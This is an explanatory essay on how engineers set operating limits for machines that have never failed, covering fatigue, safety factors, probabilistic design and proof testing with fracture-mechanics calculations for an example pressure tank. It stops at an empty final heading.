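# Safety margins without failure data: how engineers extrapolate from tested cycles to untested ones

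## Setting a limit for a machine that has never failed

An operating limit is the highest load a machine may carry in service, or the largest number of times it may be used. The maximum weight on the plate inside a lift is an operating limit, and so is the number of flights after which an airline must scrap a turbine disc. Some limits have the force of law. In Great Britain, under *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000*, the user of an installed pressure system must establish its safe operating limits before operating it.

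For most machines, the limit comes from experience, especially of failure. Suppose a bus company runs a thousand buses of one model, and a few brake hoses begin to burst in their ninth year. The company now knows roughly how long a hose lasts and how much that varies. It can replace every hose at six years and expect very few to burst.

Engineers can also use past failures to estimate a failure rate. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, uses a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Because the count included early flights, in which designers find and fix their mistakes, Feynman estimated the rate for mature rockets at perhaps 1 in 50. NASA's managers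 put the Shuttle's chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if they had been right, any feasible amount of testing would have produced only perfect flights, and nobody could have calculated a precise failure rate from them.

Some machines start out with no failure data, whatever their true failure rate, because only one or a handful exist and nobody has yet seen one break. New deep-diving hulls and crewed spacecraft on their early flights are examples. The problem became widely known in June 2023, when the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic with five people aboard. The US accident investigators' report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (NTSB, 2025), counts only nine other known crewed submersibles able to reach 4,000 metres. Somebody still has to set a limit for such a machine, using evidence other than failures.

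### Loads, cycles and ways of breaking

A load is any force that strains a structure, such as the weight of books on a shelf. A structure's strength is the load at which it fails. For the shelf, that is the weight of books that brings it down. A cycle is one complete loading and unloading, so bending a paper clip and straightening it again is one cycle. One bend won't break the clip, but enough of them will, so its strength against a single load and its endurance under repeated loads are different properties.

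A failure mode is a particular way of breaking. A plastic drinking straw stretches and then tears when its ends are pulled apart, but it folds in the middle under a much smaller force when its ends are pushed together. A structure therefore has a separate strength for each failure mode, and calculating how far it is from tearing doesn't tell an engineer how far it is from folding.

A test article is the specimen, model or prototype that engineers test in place of the one people will use. When a crash laboratory drives a car into a wall, that car is the test article. No one will ever know for certain how the car in a buyer's garage would have fared against the same wall.

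### Four extrapolations

To extrapolate is to draw a conclusion about cases beyond those that anyone has observed. "It held before, so it will hold again" can cover any of four extrapolations, and often covers several at once:

1. To a higher load. The shelf holds twenty books, so it will hold thirty.
2. To more cycles. The paper clip has stood ten bends, so it will stand twenty.
3. From a test article to another article. One car did well against the wall, so the next car off the line would too.
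4. To different conditions of use. The tyre grips on a dry road, so it will grip on a wet one.

Nineteenth-century experiments on iron show that evidence for one of these may be worth little for the others. In 1860 the British engineer William Fairbairn set out to learn how repeated loading affects a railway bridge. The Board of Trade, which regulated railways, had limited the stress in wrought-iron bridges to 5 tons per square inch. When Fairbairn asked for the principle behind the figure, the Board repeated the rule. Engineers disagreed widely, and by Fairbairn's account Isambard Kingdom Brunel had been prepared to load a bridge to one-third or even two-fifths of its breaking weight.

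Fairbairn's *Experiments to Determine the Effect of Impact, Vibratory Action, and Long-Continued Changes* (1864) describes a wrought-iron girder with a 20-foot span and a calculated breaking weight of 12 tons. Machinery driven by a water-wheel laid a load on the girder and lifted it off about eight times a minute, night and day. Fairbairn began with a quarter of the breaking weight. After 596,790 loadings he raised the load to two-sevenths, or 3.5 tons, and continued until the total reached one million loadings. At each load the girder's sag stayed the same to within about a hundredth of an inch, and he found no damage. When he raised the load to two-fifths, about 4.7 tons, the girder broke after 5,175 more loadings.

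The last increase raised the load by only a third, to a level still far below 12 tons. A million successes at the lighter loads had not shown what this increase would do. Surviving a steady load can mislead in the same way. In an earlier experiment Fairbairn had hung 392 pounds on a cast-iron bar, and between June 1838 and April 1842 its sag grew by less than a hundredth of an inch. Bars of the same iron broke at once under 448 pounds, one-seventh more.

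Strength under a single load did not predict how many cycles the girder would last either. According to the calculation, it could have carried 12 tons once, and it carried 4.7 tons on both the first and the thousandth loading. Anyone who checked it after one loading, or after five thousand, would have passed it.

Fairbairn reports tests that Captains James and Galton made for a government commission appointed in 1848, in which a rotating cam bent iron bars repeatedly. They bent two similar bars as far as a third of the breaking weight would. One broke after 51,538 bends, while the other took 100,000 and seemed no weaker. A similar gap mattered in the 1950s, when cabins of the Comet, the first jet airliner, burst in service after far fewer flights than a test cabin had withstood. How the load was applied mattered even more. When James and Galton bent bars as far as half the breaking weight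 would, using a cam that shook them on the way down, one bar broke after 28,602 bends and another survived 30,000. With a cam that pushed the bar down and released it suddenly, three bars broke after 490, 617 and 900 bends.

Fairbairn patched the broken girder and loaded it more than three million times at a quarter of the breaking weight, again with no visible change. At one-third of the breaking weight, it broke after 313,000 loadings. He thought it more than probable that the three million light loadings had already injured it, in which case 313,000 understates what a fresh girder would bear. The same doubt applies to the 5,175. Yet he also calculated that if a girder could take 12 million loadings at a quarter of the breaking weight, a bridge that carried 100 a day would last 328 years. His girder had borne only about a quarter of that number. If light loads were doing hidden damage,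 as he suspected, he had no grounds for assuming that it would survive the other nine million.

### Why past success does not prove future success

All four extrapolations face what philosophers call the problem of induction. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs the argument that David Hume published in 1739. Predicting the next case from past ones requires assuming that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot prove this assumption, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because arguing that the assumption will keep holding since it always has already relies on it. Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, gave the problem its best-known illustration, a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck.

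Of the replies to Hume, the philosopher of science John Norton's is the nearest to engineering practice. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, therefore all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, therefore all do. The two have the same form, but chemists rightly trust the first after a few measurements, and nobody should trust the second, because samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures. Norton concludes that facts of this sort justify inductions, and not any general rule about going from "some" to "all". The risk then lies in whether a particular claim about the material is true, which one can gather evidence on, rather than in whether the past is a good guide.

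Norton grants that such facts rest on earlier inductions, which rest on others, and Henderson notes doubts about whether Norton's theory can do without general rules. Whether Norton has answered Hume is open to dispute. Either way, someone setting an operating limit can use his more modest point that an argument from experience is only as good as the facts that make the old and new cases alike. Engineers can often check those facts.

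### Statistical and physical support

Engineers have two kinds of support for a limit. One is statistical, such as "it has worked N times". It requires no knowledge of how the machine works, only enough trials and some assurance that the next use will resemble them. The rocket count that Feynman used was strong statistical support because it was large and included failures.

A limit has physical support when engineers know how the machine breaks and how far it is from breaking. Feynman described how makers of aircraft engines usually learn this. They test the materials first, then bearings and other large parts one at a time, and finally the complete engine, when they already know its failure modes and what its materials can bear. NASA designed and assembled the Shuttle's main engine all at once. When cracks appeared in its turbine blades, engineers had to find out what had started them and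 how long a cracked blade would last, which is very expensive to do by testing complete engines.

Two parts with identical records of success can have very different lifetimes left. Suppose two steel gas cylinders each have a flaw 1 mm deep in a weld, and each will burst when its flaw reaches 5 mm. Each filling deepens the flaw by 0.01 mm in one cylinder and 0.001 mm in the other. (Real cracks grow faster as they deepen, but steady growth keeps the arithmetic simple.) The first will burst at about the 400th filling and the second at about the 4,000th. After 50 fillings, both have 50 successes and no failures, so nobody could use those records to tell which will burst first. An inspector who measured the flaws would find one at 1.5 mm and the other at 1.05 mm, and could calculate how many fillings each had left.

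But the inspector has to measure the right thing. Fairbairn measured his girder's sag through more than three million loadings and saw no change, although the iron was wearing out if his suspicion was correct. Sag is a good measure of stiffness but a poor measure of how close a girder is to cracking. Physical support fails in this way whenever a structure breaks by a mode that nobody had considered. It also depends on statistics, since the strength of a steel is found by breaking many samples. Statistical support always depends on the physical premise that nothing in the machine is changing from one success to the next, which was false for the girder at 4.7 tons.

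### The example tank

The worked examples use an imaginary machine, a thick-walled tank of welded steel that holds gas under pressure. It is the only one of its design. When the tank is full, the gas produces a stress of 250 megapascals (MPa) in the wall, so each square millimetre of steel carries 250 newtons, about the weight of a 25 kg sack. Emptying the tank returns the stress to nearly zero, so each filling counts as one cycle. Before the tank entered service, its makers proof-tested it by loading it once to 375 MPa, 1.5 times the working stress, and it held. Its owner has since filled it 50 times without failure and wants to fill it 500 more times.

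The owner is mainly asking for more cycles, 550 in all, or eleven times the present record. The load would be no higher, since every new filling would stop at 250 MPa and the tank has already withstood 375 MPa, though only once. The 50 fillings on record apply directly because they were done on the same tank. Laboratory data on how such steel cracks would have to be extrapolated to this tank, because they come from other pieces of steel with other welds. If the owner changed the conditions, for example by using a different gas or keeping the tank outdoors in winter, that would add an extrapolation that neither the proof test nor the 50 fillings covers.

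The tank has passed one proof test and been filled 50 times without failure. The owner has only this evidence for judging whether a 51st filling is safe, and the same evidence for a 550th, which goes much further beyond what the tank has already done. What would justify filling it again, and how many times?

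## Safety factors and what they cover

The most common argument for filling the tank again is that it is much stronger than it needs to be. A safety factor measures this extra strength as the load at which engineers expect a structure to fail divided by the highest load they allow in service.

The safety factor depends on what counts as failure. Steel under a light load springs back when the load is removed. Past its yield strength it stays stretched, and at its ultimate strength it breaks. If the tank's steel yields at 400 MPa and breaks at 600 MPa, a working stress of 250 MPa gives a factor of 1.6 against yielding and 2.4 against bursting. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) points out that each factor protects against one mechanism, so fatigue needs its own, which engineers may express as a ratio of lifetimes (a life factor). Fairbairn's girder broke under repeated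 loads even though it had a factor of about 2.5 against breaking under a single load. The definition also assumes that the service load does no damage, which is why Feynman objected when Shuttle managers claimed a "safety factor of three" for a seal that had partly burned away.

Aerospace engineers call the highest load they expect in service the limit load, and multiply it by the required factor to get the ultimate load. They also report a "margin of safety". Missouri S&T's *Allowable Stresses and Loads* gives the simplest version, the factor minus one, so the tank's factor of 2.4 becomes a margin of 140%. In practice, engineers usually include the required factor in the calculation. If a rule demanded a factor of 2 against bursting, they would compare 600 MPa with 500 MPa and report a margin of 20%. A margin of zero therefore means imminent failure in the first version, but in the second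 it means the tank just meets the rule.

### Knockdown factors

A safety factor is the load at which a structure fails divided by the load it is expected to carry, so any error in the failure load makes the factor wrong too. For thin shells under compression, such as a rocket's fuel tank standing on its end, the calculated failure load can be several times too high. An empty drinks can, for example, will often bear a person's weight but collapse when somebody touches its side. Early calculations assumed perfectly shaped shells, but experimenters who crushed many thin cylinders between the 1920s and the early 1970s found that they buckled at far lower loads than theory predicted. *On the Development of Shell Buckling Knockdown Factors* traces the discovery that small imperfections were a cause.

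Engineers correct for this by multiplying the calculated load by a knockdown factor, set low enough that the result is below the buckling load measured in every test on that kind of shell. For plain cylinders squeezed end to end, the factor is usually a quarter or a third. If a calculation predicts buckling at 900 kilonewtons (kN), a knockdown factor of one third reduces that to 300 kN, and a safety factor of 1.5 then gives an operating limit of 200 kN. The calculated load is 4.5 times the limit, but the safety factor is only 1.5, because the knockdown factor just corrects the predicted buckling load to a realistic value.

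Another test can always reduce a lower bound based on past tests, and the bound applies only to the kinds of shell that people have crushed. NASA's guide to buckling in cylinders dates from 1965, and Hilburger, who wrote its 2020 revision, explains that newer structural layouts, materials and computer tools had made an update necessary. The engineers who calculated implosion depths for Titan's carbon-fibre hulls had no comparable record of crushed hulls to use in correcting their calculations.

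### What the number has to absorb

According to Hansson's summary of standard accounts of structural mechanics, a safety factor should compensate for higher loads than expected, worse material than expected, imperfect theories of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error.

Three NASA engineers, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, disagree sharply with that list in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. They say the factor is there for loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover analysis mistakes, poor design, material variation, or manufacturing errors such as misdrilled holes. They attribute it to luck when the factor saves a structure with one of those faults.

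Their position makes sense only because aerospace engineers deal with those problems elsewhere. For example, they calculate with a statistical minimum strength for an alloy instead of the average. One such minimum is the "A-basis" value, which at least 99% of the material should exceed. Inspectors are supposed to catch the misdrilled holes. A designer without these safeguards has to cover every error with the one factor, which can quickly be used up. Suppose that the load is 10% higher than planned, the steel is 10% weaker, and the stress under a given load is 20% higher than calculated. Together these use up 1.1 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.47, of a factor of 1.5. The structure would then break if a wall were 5% too thin.

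Loads sometimes exceed the limit. Zipay and colleagues list a BOAC Boeing 707 that broke up over Japan in 1966 in a gust well beyond its design limit, and a China Airlines Boeing 747 that survived a fall of 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes in 1985. On the first Shuttle flight, the pressure wave from booster ignition came at a higher frequency than engineers had expected, matched the orbiter's natural bending frequency, and buckled a strut.

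The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argued in 1993 that the greatest danger to the public from buildings was gross error in design or construction, and that too much attention to adjusting safety factors disguised this danger. A safety factor can cover a 20% error in a calculation, but it won't help if the builders leave out a beam.

### Where the customary values came from

In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his flying machine to bear about five times his own weight. By the 1920s, American designers spoke of a safety factor of 2 for aircraft, though they had no firm idea of the loads that pilots imposed. *Factor of Safety*, by the US Air Force engineers Muller and Schmid (1978), describes how flight tests undermined that figure. The Army's PW-9 fighter had a design strength of 12 G, or 12 times its weight, so a factor of 2 allowed for loads of up to 6 G. In tests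 reported in 1930, pilots took it to 9 G, which implies a factor of only 1.33.

In the same tests, engineers measured loads on the PW-9's tail of up to two-thirds of the design value. The original report assumed a factor of 2, under which flight loads should have reached only half the design value, and so concluded that the design loads should go up. A second report assumed a factor of 1.5 and concluded from the same measurements that the design loads were about right. Muller and Schmid say that nobody could have supported either value statistically. Opinion moved towards 1.5 because aircraft were regularly flying at two-thirds of their design strength and coming back undamaged. The Army Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tails in 1930 and for whole aircraft in 1934, and US regulations still require it for airliners. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps specification of 1936, later called the figure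 "an opinion" of what was representative of service flying.

When the Air Corps chose a safety factor of 1.5, the aluminium alloy in use broke at 55,000 pounds per square inch and yielded at 32,000, a ratio of about 1.7. This conflicts with the popular story that 1.5 is the ratio of ultimate to yield strength in aircraft aluminium. The ratio was roughly 1.5 for the alloy 24ST, but that alloy was just coming into use.

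Spacecraft engineers use a safety factor of 1.4, which an Air Force laboratory chose to save weight on the booster of the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a crewed spaceplane that never flew. Muller and Schmid stress that the laboratory meant the figure for that booster alone, and only together with a factor of 1.1 against yielding. NASA's programmes adopted the 1.4 but accepted a yield factor of 1.0. NASA did add other protections, including steering updates on launch day to limit loads during ascent and restrictions on how crews flew re-entry. When NASA wrote a common standard in 1996, a working group of its structural engineers settled on 1.4 by consensus. Zipay and colleagues estimate that going from 1.5 to 1.4 cuts an aircraft's structural weight by only about 4%.

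The safety factors in the American boiler and pressure vessel code have the best claim to rest on long experience. According to a history by Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder, reprinted in an Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) study of the code, the factor on ultimate strength was 5 before the Second World War. The code's committees cut it to 4 during the war to save steel, so for a given steel and pressure, a wall that had to be 50 mm thick could be about 40 mm. In the late 1990s they reduced it to 3.5 after a review of improvements in construction since the 1940s. Bernstein and Yoder justify the reductions by citing better analysis and inspection, compulsory quality control and a long satisfactory record.

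ASME (1969), the society that publishes the code, explained how better analysis could replace part of the safety factor. The ordinary rules only made the wall thick enough for the average stress around the vessel. Stresses are higher at corners and openings, and the code allowed for them with design rules for those details and with the safety factor. Once engineers could calculate these local stresses, ASME saw no reason to keep the larger factor, which "really reflected lack of knowledge". The code now allows a factor as low as 2.4, the same as the example tank's, if the maker does the detailed analysis. Before the war, a tank with that factor would have had less than half the required strength.

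### The same factor, different risks

If a batch of structures has an average strength of 150 and faces an average load of 100, in the same units, its safety factor is 1.5. Strength and load both vary, and engineers describe the spread with the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. A structure fails when its load exceeds its strength. If strength and load are independent and each follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, strength minus load is also normally distributed. Its average is 50, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two standard deviations.

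If strength and load each have a standard deviation of 10, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 14.1. Failure occurs when the difference falls 50 ÷ 14.1, or about 3.5, standard deviations below its average, which happens about twice in 10,000 cases. If the standard deviation of strength is 30 instead, failure is only 1.6 standard deviations below the average.

| Average strength | Standard deviation of strength | Average load | Standard deviation of load | Safety factor | Chance of failure |
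|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 1.5 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 150 | 30 | 100 | 10 | 1.5 | 6 in 100 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.5 in 100 |

The structure with a factor of 2 is over a hundred times as likely to fail as the safer of the two with 1.5. Using minimum strengths instead of averages removes part of the problem. If the standard deviation is 10, 99% of the structures are stronger than about 127, but if it is 30, that figure drops to 80. An engineer who worked from minimums would see that the more variable structure couldn't reliably carry a load of 100.

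Uncertain loads have a similar effect. Zipay and colleagues suggest a simple model in which every structure fails at exactly the ultimate load, and loads are normally distributed around zero. If the limit load is three standard deviations from zero, a factor of 1.5 puts failure at 4.5 standard deviations, and the chance that a load exceeds it is about 3 in a million. Cutting the factor to 1.4 quadruples that chance. If the limit load is only two standard deviations from zero, a factor of 1.5 leaves a chance of more than 1 in 1,000.

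### Should a probability replace the factor?

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a paper from the probabilistic school, uses such calculations to argue for replacing the safety factor with the probability of failure. Strength and load both vary, so their quotient varies too, and any single value of the factor is only the middle of a range. A probability can be compared across bridges and aircraft, and it can combine the risks of sudden overload and fatigue. It can also show designers where extra metal would reduce the risk most, whereas a uniform factor adds the same proportion everywhere.

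Hansson replies that a safety factor also protects against things that can't be given a meaningful probability. Three of the five purposes he lists for safety factors concern errors in the theory or in how people apply it, and he doubts that a calculation can correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would still fit them, since the calculation may be wrong and a mistake would be disastrous.

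His second argument applies even to ordinary variation. Very low probabilities depend on the extreme ends of a distribution, where there is little or no data. Suppose a structure always fails at a load of 150, and the load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. If the load follows a normal distribution, it exceeds 150 about once in 3.5 million cases. If it follows a lognormal distribution, which has a slightly longer upper end, it exceeds 150 about once in 50,000 cases. The calculated risk differs by a factor of about 70, but a few dozen measurements would rarely show which distribution is right, because both put the chance of a load above 110 at about 16%.

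Probabilistic designers have conceded part of this. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, a recent paper in the journal *Structural Safety*, describes calculated failure probabilities as nominal, meaning that they depend on a model and on the available observations. Hansson makes a strong case for keeping some reserve beyond the calculation, but his argument doesn't establish how large the factor should be. If unknown errors can't be given a probability, nobody can show that a factor of 1.5 is enough to cover them. Extra strength also doesn't help against every surprise. Doubling the thickness of a wall may do nothing for a vessel made of steel that turns brittle in the cold.

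*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) recommends using both safety factors and probabilistic design, with probabilities for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures. Building codes already mix the two. In load and resistance factor design, engineers multiply each load by its own factor and reduce the strength by another. American codes commonly multiply a building's own weight by 1.2 and the weight of its contents by 1.6, because the contents are harder to predict, and they count 90% of a steel member's yield strength. A beam carrying 100 units of each load must then have a strength of (120 + 160) ÷ 0.9, or 311, which is 1.56 times the total load. If 180 of the 200 units are the building's own weight, the required strength is 276, or 1.38 times the load. *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor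 Approach* (Larsen and Raju) argues for the same approach in aerospace. It notes that setting the factors takes intensive studies of loads and strengths, and engineers rarely have that data for a one-off machine.

### Margins divided by uncertainties

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, but the directors of its weapons laboratories must still report every year on whether the warheads would work. Since 2001 the laboratories have used a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. It treats a warhead's operation as a chain of events, each of which must pass a threshold. The margin, M, is the distance between the expected value and the threshold. The uncertainty, U, is the combined possible error in those two estimates. The laboratories want M divided by U to be well above 1.

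The National Academies evaluation that includes *Use of the QMU Methodology* gives a detonator as an example. Experiments show that the detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5. Its firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin (M) is 50 volts and the total uncertainty (U) is 15 volts, so M/U is 3.3. The safety factor would be 1.5 whatever the uncertainties were, but if the threshold were uncertain by 45 volts instead of 5, M/U would fall to 0.9 and the detonator might not fire.

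The National Academies committee called QMU sound and valuable but found serious gaps. The computer models omitted or only crudely represented some physical processes, and the laboratories adjusted four parameters in them to match old explosive tests. Few of those tests had been near a threshold, where the margin runs out. The laboratories had not finished listing the thresholds that mattered. They had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two, a choice that doubles or halves the ratio of margin to uncertainty. There was also no clear way to determine how close a new problem was to the cases covered by past experiments without relying heavily on expert judgement.

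The committee also separated two situations that both give a figure of 90%. In one, manufacturing varies, and 90% of the devices work. In the other, the devices are identical but the designers are unsure of the physics, so there is a 90% chance that all of them work and a 10% chance that none do. Using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99% in the first case but leaves it at 90% in the second. The owner of a single machine often faces the second kind of uncertainty. If its designers have misunderstood how it fails, every part based on that misunderstanding, including the backups, has the same fault.

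Quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) remains in use. JASON (2026), a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied how plutonium cores age and defined a core's lifetime as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin.

### Borrowed experience

The argument that a customary factor makes a machine safe has three premises:

1. Structures of a certain class, which engineers designed with this factor, have rarely failed.
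2. The new structure belongs to that class. Its loads, materials, failure modes, analysis and workmanship are similar.
3. Engineers designed the new structure with the same factor.

Engineers infer that a new structure will probably not fail because older structures with the same safety factor rarely did. They can calculate the new structure's factor, and for aircraft and boilers there is a long record of how older structures performed. The extrapolation depends on the new structure resembling the older ones in the ways that affect failure. If it does not, the factor still correctly describes the calculated strength, but the older structures' record is no longer evidence that the factor is adequate.

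NASA's factor of 2 for untested parts came to be used outside the conditions that justified it. According to Zipay and colleagues, some Air Force payloads early in the Shuttle programme needed small changes before they could fly. The payloads had already passed tests to their ultimate loads, so engineers agreed to approve the changes by calculation if the calculations showed a factor of 2. Other projects adopted the figure, until people were citing it as a reason not to test structures at all. The rules for NASA's Constellation programme, which Orion inherited, eventually stated that no factor removes the need for testing.

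Raising the safety factor for an unfamiliar design can compensate for a weaker second premise if the design breaks in a familiar way. For example, Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* advises amateur aircraft builders to use a factor of 2 for composite materials instead of the usual 1.5. If the design fails in a new way, the old class of structures provides no evidence of how much extra strength would prevent that failure. The National Academies committee found a similar limit with warheads. It concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new design without a nuclear test, but only if the design was sufficiently "close" to ones they had already tested, and it asked them to find ways to measure closeness.

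There is more reason to trust the example tank than most one-off machines, because welded steel vessels are a large class with a good record. If its makers followed the code's rules on steel, welding and inspection, its factor of 2.4 is good evidence that it won't burst from a single ordinary filling. It is weaker evidence that the tank will survive 500 more, because ASME warned in 1969 that vessels under highly repetitive loading might need more than the ordinary rules. The calculated factor would also be the same if one of this tank's welds had a serious flaw.

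## Proof tests and what one overload rules out

The example tank's proof test loaded the tank's own welds, so it could have exposed a serious flaw in one of them, which the calculated safety factor could not. A tank that held 375 MPa could have held 250 MPa on the same day, but it is less obvious why the owner can learn anything from the test about the 550th filling.

*Significant Issues in Proof Testing* (Chell, McClung and colleagues, 1994), a review for NASA, says that before 1959 engineers used proof tests to expose bad material and workmanship, but could not use a pass to quantify later performance in service. Fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks grow and when they break a structure, made this possible.

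### From a pass to a number of fillings

Engineers start with the worst crack that could have survived the test and calculate how many fillings would make it dangerous.

A crack concentrates stress at its tip. Engineers measure the concentration with the stress intensity, K:

K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress in the surrounding metal, a is the depth of the crack, and Y, taken as 1 in this example, corrects for the shapes of the crack and the part. The metal breaks when K reaches a value called its toughness, which laboratories measure by breaking cracked samples. Suppose the tank's steel has a toughness of 50 MPa√m (megapascals times the square root of metres).

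At the proof stress of 375 MPa, K reaches 50 when the crack is (50 ÷ 375)² ÷ π metres deep, or about 5.7 mm. A deeper crack would have burst the tank in the test, and the tank survived, so its deepest crack was at most 5.7 mm. At the working stress of 250 MPa, the same formula gives a critical depth of (50 ÷ 250)² ÷ π metres, or 12.7 mm. A crack therefore has to grow by at least 7 mm before an ordinary filling can burst the tank.

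The Paris law describes how fast cracks grow under repeated loads:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

The left side is the growth per cycle, and ΔK is the amount by which K rises and falls in each cycle. C and m are constants that laboratories measure for each metal. For this steel, let C be 1 × 10⁻¹¹ (in metres per cycle, with K in MPa√m) and m be 3. Each filling takes the stress from nearly zero to 250 MPa, so for a 5.7 mm crack ΔK is about 33, and the crack deepens by 0.00037 mm. At 12.7 mm ΔK is 50, and the growth per filling is more than three times as fast. Adding up the growth from one depth to the other, by integrating the Paris law, gives

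N = 2 ÷ (CΔσ³π^1.5) × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁)

where Δσ is 250 MPa, a₀ is 5.7 mm and a₁ is 12.7 mm, both in metres. The answer is about 10,200 fillings.

Over the 550 fillings the owner wants in all, even the worst crack that could have survived the test would deepen by only about 0.2 mm. The tank has a life factor of about 18, whereas NASA's *COPV Damage Tolerance Life Demonstration Guidelines* (2025) apply a factor of 4 to the cracks in spacecraft gas tanks. This calculation uses one overload and laboratory data about how the steel cracks, not the 50 successful fillings.

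A long shallow crack grows differently from a short deep one, so Chell and colleagues recommend calculating the life for a range of crack shapes and using the shortest life. They also warn that the formula for K ignores yielding around the crack's tip and so overstates the size of crack a structure can bear. This error matters most when the stress is close to the yield strength, as it was in the tank's proof test.

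### Tougher steel, shorter guarantee

Suppose the steel is twice as tough, at 100 MPa√m, and the wall is thick enough to contain large cracks. Both crack depths then quadruple. The proof test could have missed a crack of up to 22.6 mm, and the critical depth is 50.9 mm. The crack has much farther to grow, but deep cracks grow much faster than shallow ones, so the guaranteed life falls to about 5,100 fillings, half what it was.

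When m is 3, the formula for the life simplifies to

N = 2(σp − σs) ÷ (πCσs³Kc)

where σp is the proof stress, σs the working stress and Kc the toughness. Toughness is in the denominator, so doubling it halves N. The tank itself is no worse for being tougher. A crack 5.7 mm deep would take about 20,400 fillings to burst it, twice as many as before. But the test can no longer exclude cracks between 5.7 and 22.6 mm, and the guarantee has to allow for them.

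For the largest crack that could have survived the test, Chell and colleagues say the safe assumption is the highest plausible toughness, whereas in design engineers normally assume that a metal is as weak as it could plausibly be. For the critical crack, they say the safe assumption is the lowest plausible toughness, because a crack may start in tougher metal and grow into less tough metal. If the toughness of the tank's steel lies anywhere between 45 and 55, the guarantee falls from 10,200 fillings to about 5,100. If it lies between 40 and 60, the largest surviving crack and the critical crack are both 8.1 mm deep, and the test guarantees no fillings. This is because the highest toughness is then 1.5 times the lowest, which exactly cancels the effect of a proof load 1.5 times the working load.

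Proof tests therefore screen best for cracks in brittle metals. *Demonstration of Initial Flaw Sizes Smaller Than Those Specified*, a section of AFGROW's damage tolerance handbook, describes how a contractor can persuade the US Air Force to accept a smaller starting crack in its calculations. The contractor can show, with 95% confidence, that inspectors find cracks of that size at least 90% of the time, or can do a proof test, which the handbook says has generally worked for more brittle materials. For tough metals, Chell and colleagues suggest that a fairly cheap inspection may find smaller cracks than a proof test would.

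Rocketdyne, which built the Shuttle's main engines, proof-tested ductile metal parts several times each and found that they survived better in service, though by the argument above the extra loadings should only have made any cracks bigger. Chell and colleagues think the explanation has to be statistical. Repeated overloads enlarge the cracks in every part, but they also break more of the badly cracked ones, so the parts that remain may be better on average.

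### Proof-loading old bridges

Engineers use the statistical version of the argument on old bridges. The drawings may be lost, or the bridge may have spent decades under heavier traffic than its designers planned for. Engineers put a heavy load on the bridge, often loaded trucks. If the bridge holds, its strength must be at least that load, so they remove all lower values from the range of strengths it might have had.

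Suppose a group of bridges is like the most variable structures in the earlier comparison of safety factors, with an average strength of 150 and a standard deviation of 30. The heaviest load each bridge will meet averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10.

| Proof load | Chance that the bridge fails the test | Chance of failure in service after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 in 100 |
| 110 | 9 in 100 | 6 in 1,000 |
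| 130 | 25 in 100 | 6 in 100,000 |

A pass at 130 cuts the risk about a thousandfold, but one bridge in four wouldn't pass. Testers stop if they see early signs of damage, and the test then shows only that the bridge can carry the load it reached.

These figures depend on the spread of strengths, which engineers tend not to know for an old bridge. *Reliability-Based Proof Load Factors for Assessment of Bridges* examines whether they could set the test load from the traffic alone. In this example, traffic alone gives a useful answer, because a bridge that has held 130 can fail only under a load above 130, and such loads occur about 1.3 times in 1,000. That is a much weaker assurance than 6 in 100,000, but it requires no assumption about how strong such bridges usually are.

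Many bridges are stronger than calculation suggests. *Bridge Reliability Evaluation Using Load Tests* (1988) found that the forces measured in bridge members were consistently lower than the calculated ones, and pointed to the way members share loads. A proof load test includes the effect of that sharing without anyone having to model it. But the calculation for bridges has no law for how damage grows, so it gives the strength on the day of the test and not how long that result holds if the steel later corrodes.

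### Temperature and surroundings

The crack argument's first condition is that the metal behaves in service as it did in the test. Suppose the makers tested the tank in a warm workshop, where the steel's toughness was 50, but the owner fills it outdoors in winter, when the toughness is 30. At 250 MPa, the critical crack is now 4.6 mm deep. The test could have missed a crack 5.7 mm deep, so the first cold filling might burst the tank.

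Testing in the cold makes the same effect useful. If the toughness is 30 in the test and 50 in service, no crack deeper than 2.0 mm can survive the test, and the guarantee rises to about 30,600 fillings. However, more tanks burst in the test, including some with cracks that would never have mattered in service.

The tank's contents can matter as much as the temperature. Some gases and liquids make cracks grow under a steady load once K passes a threshold well below the metal's toughness. If a new gas had a threshold of 20 MPa√m in this steel, any crack deeper than 2.0 mm would grow at the working stress for as long as the tank stood full. The proof test could have missed cracks nearly three times as deep, and counting fillings would not show how far they had grown.

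A proof test may also apply a different kind of load from the one likely to cause failure in service. Chell and colleagues give the example of a part that is most likely to fail during start-up, when sudden heating strains it. A test that only pressurises the part doesn't reproduce that strain.

### Damage during the test

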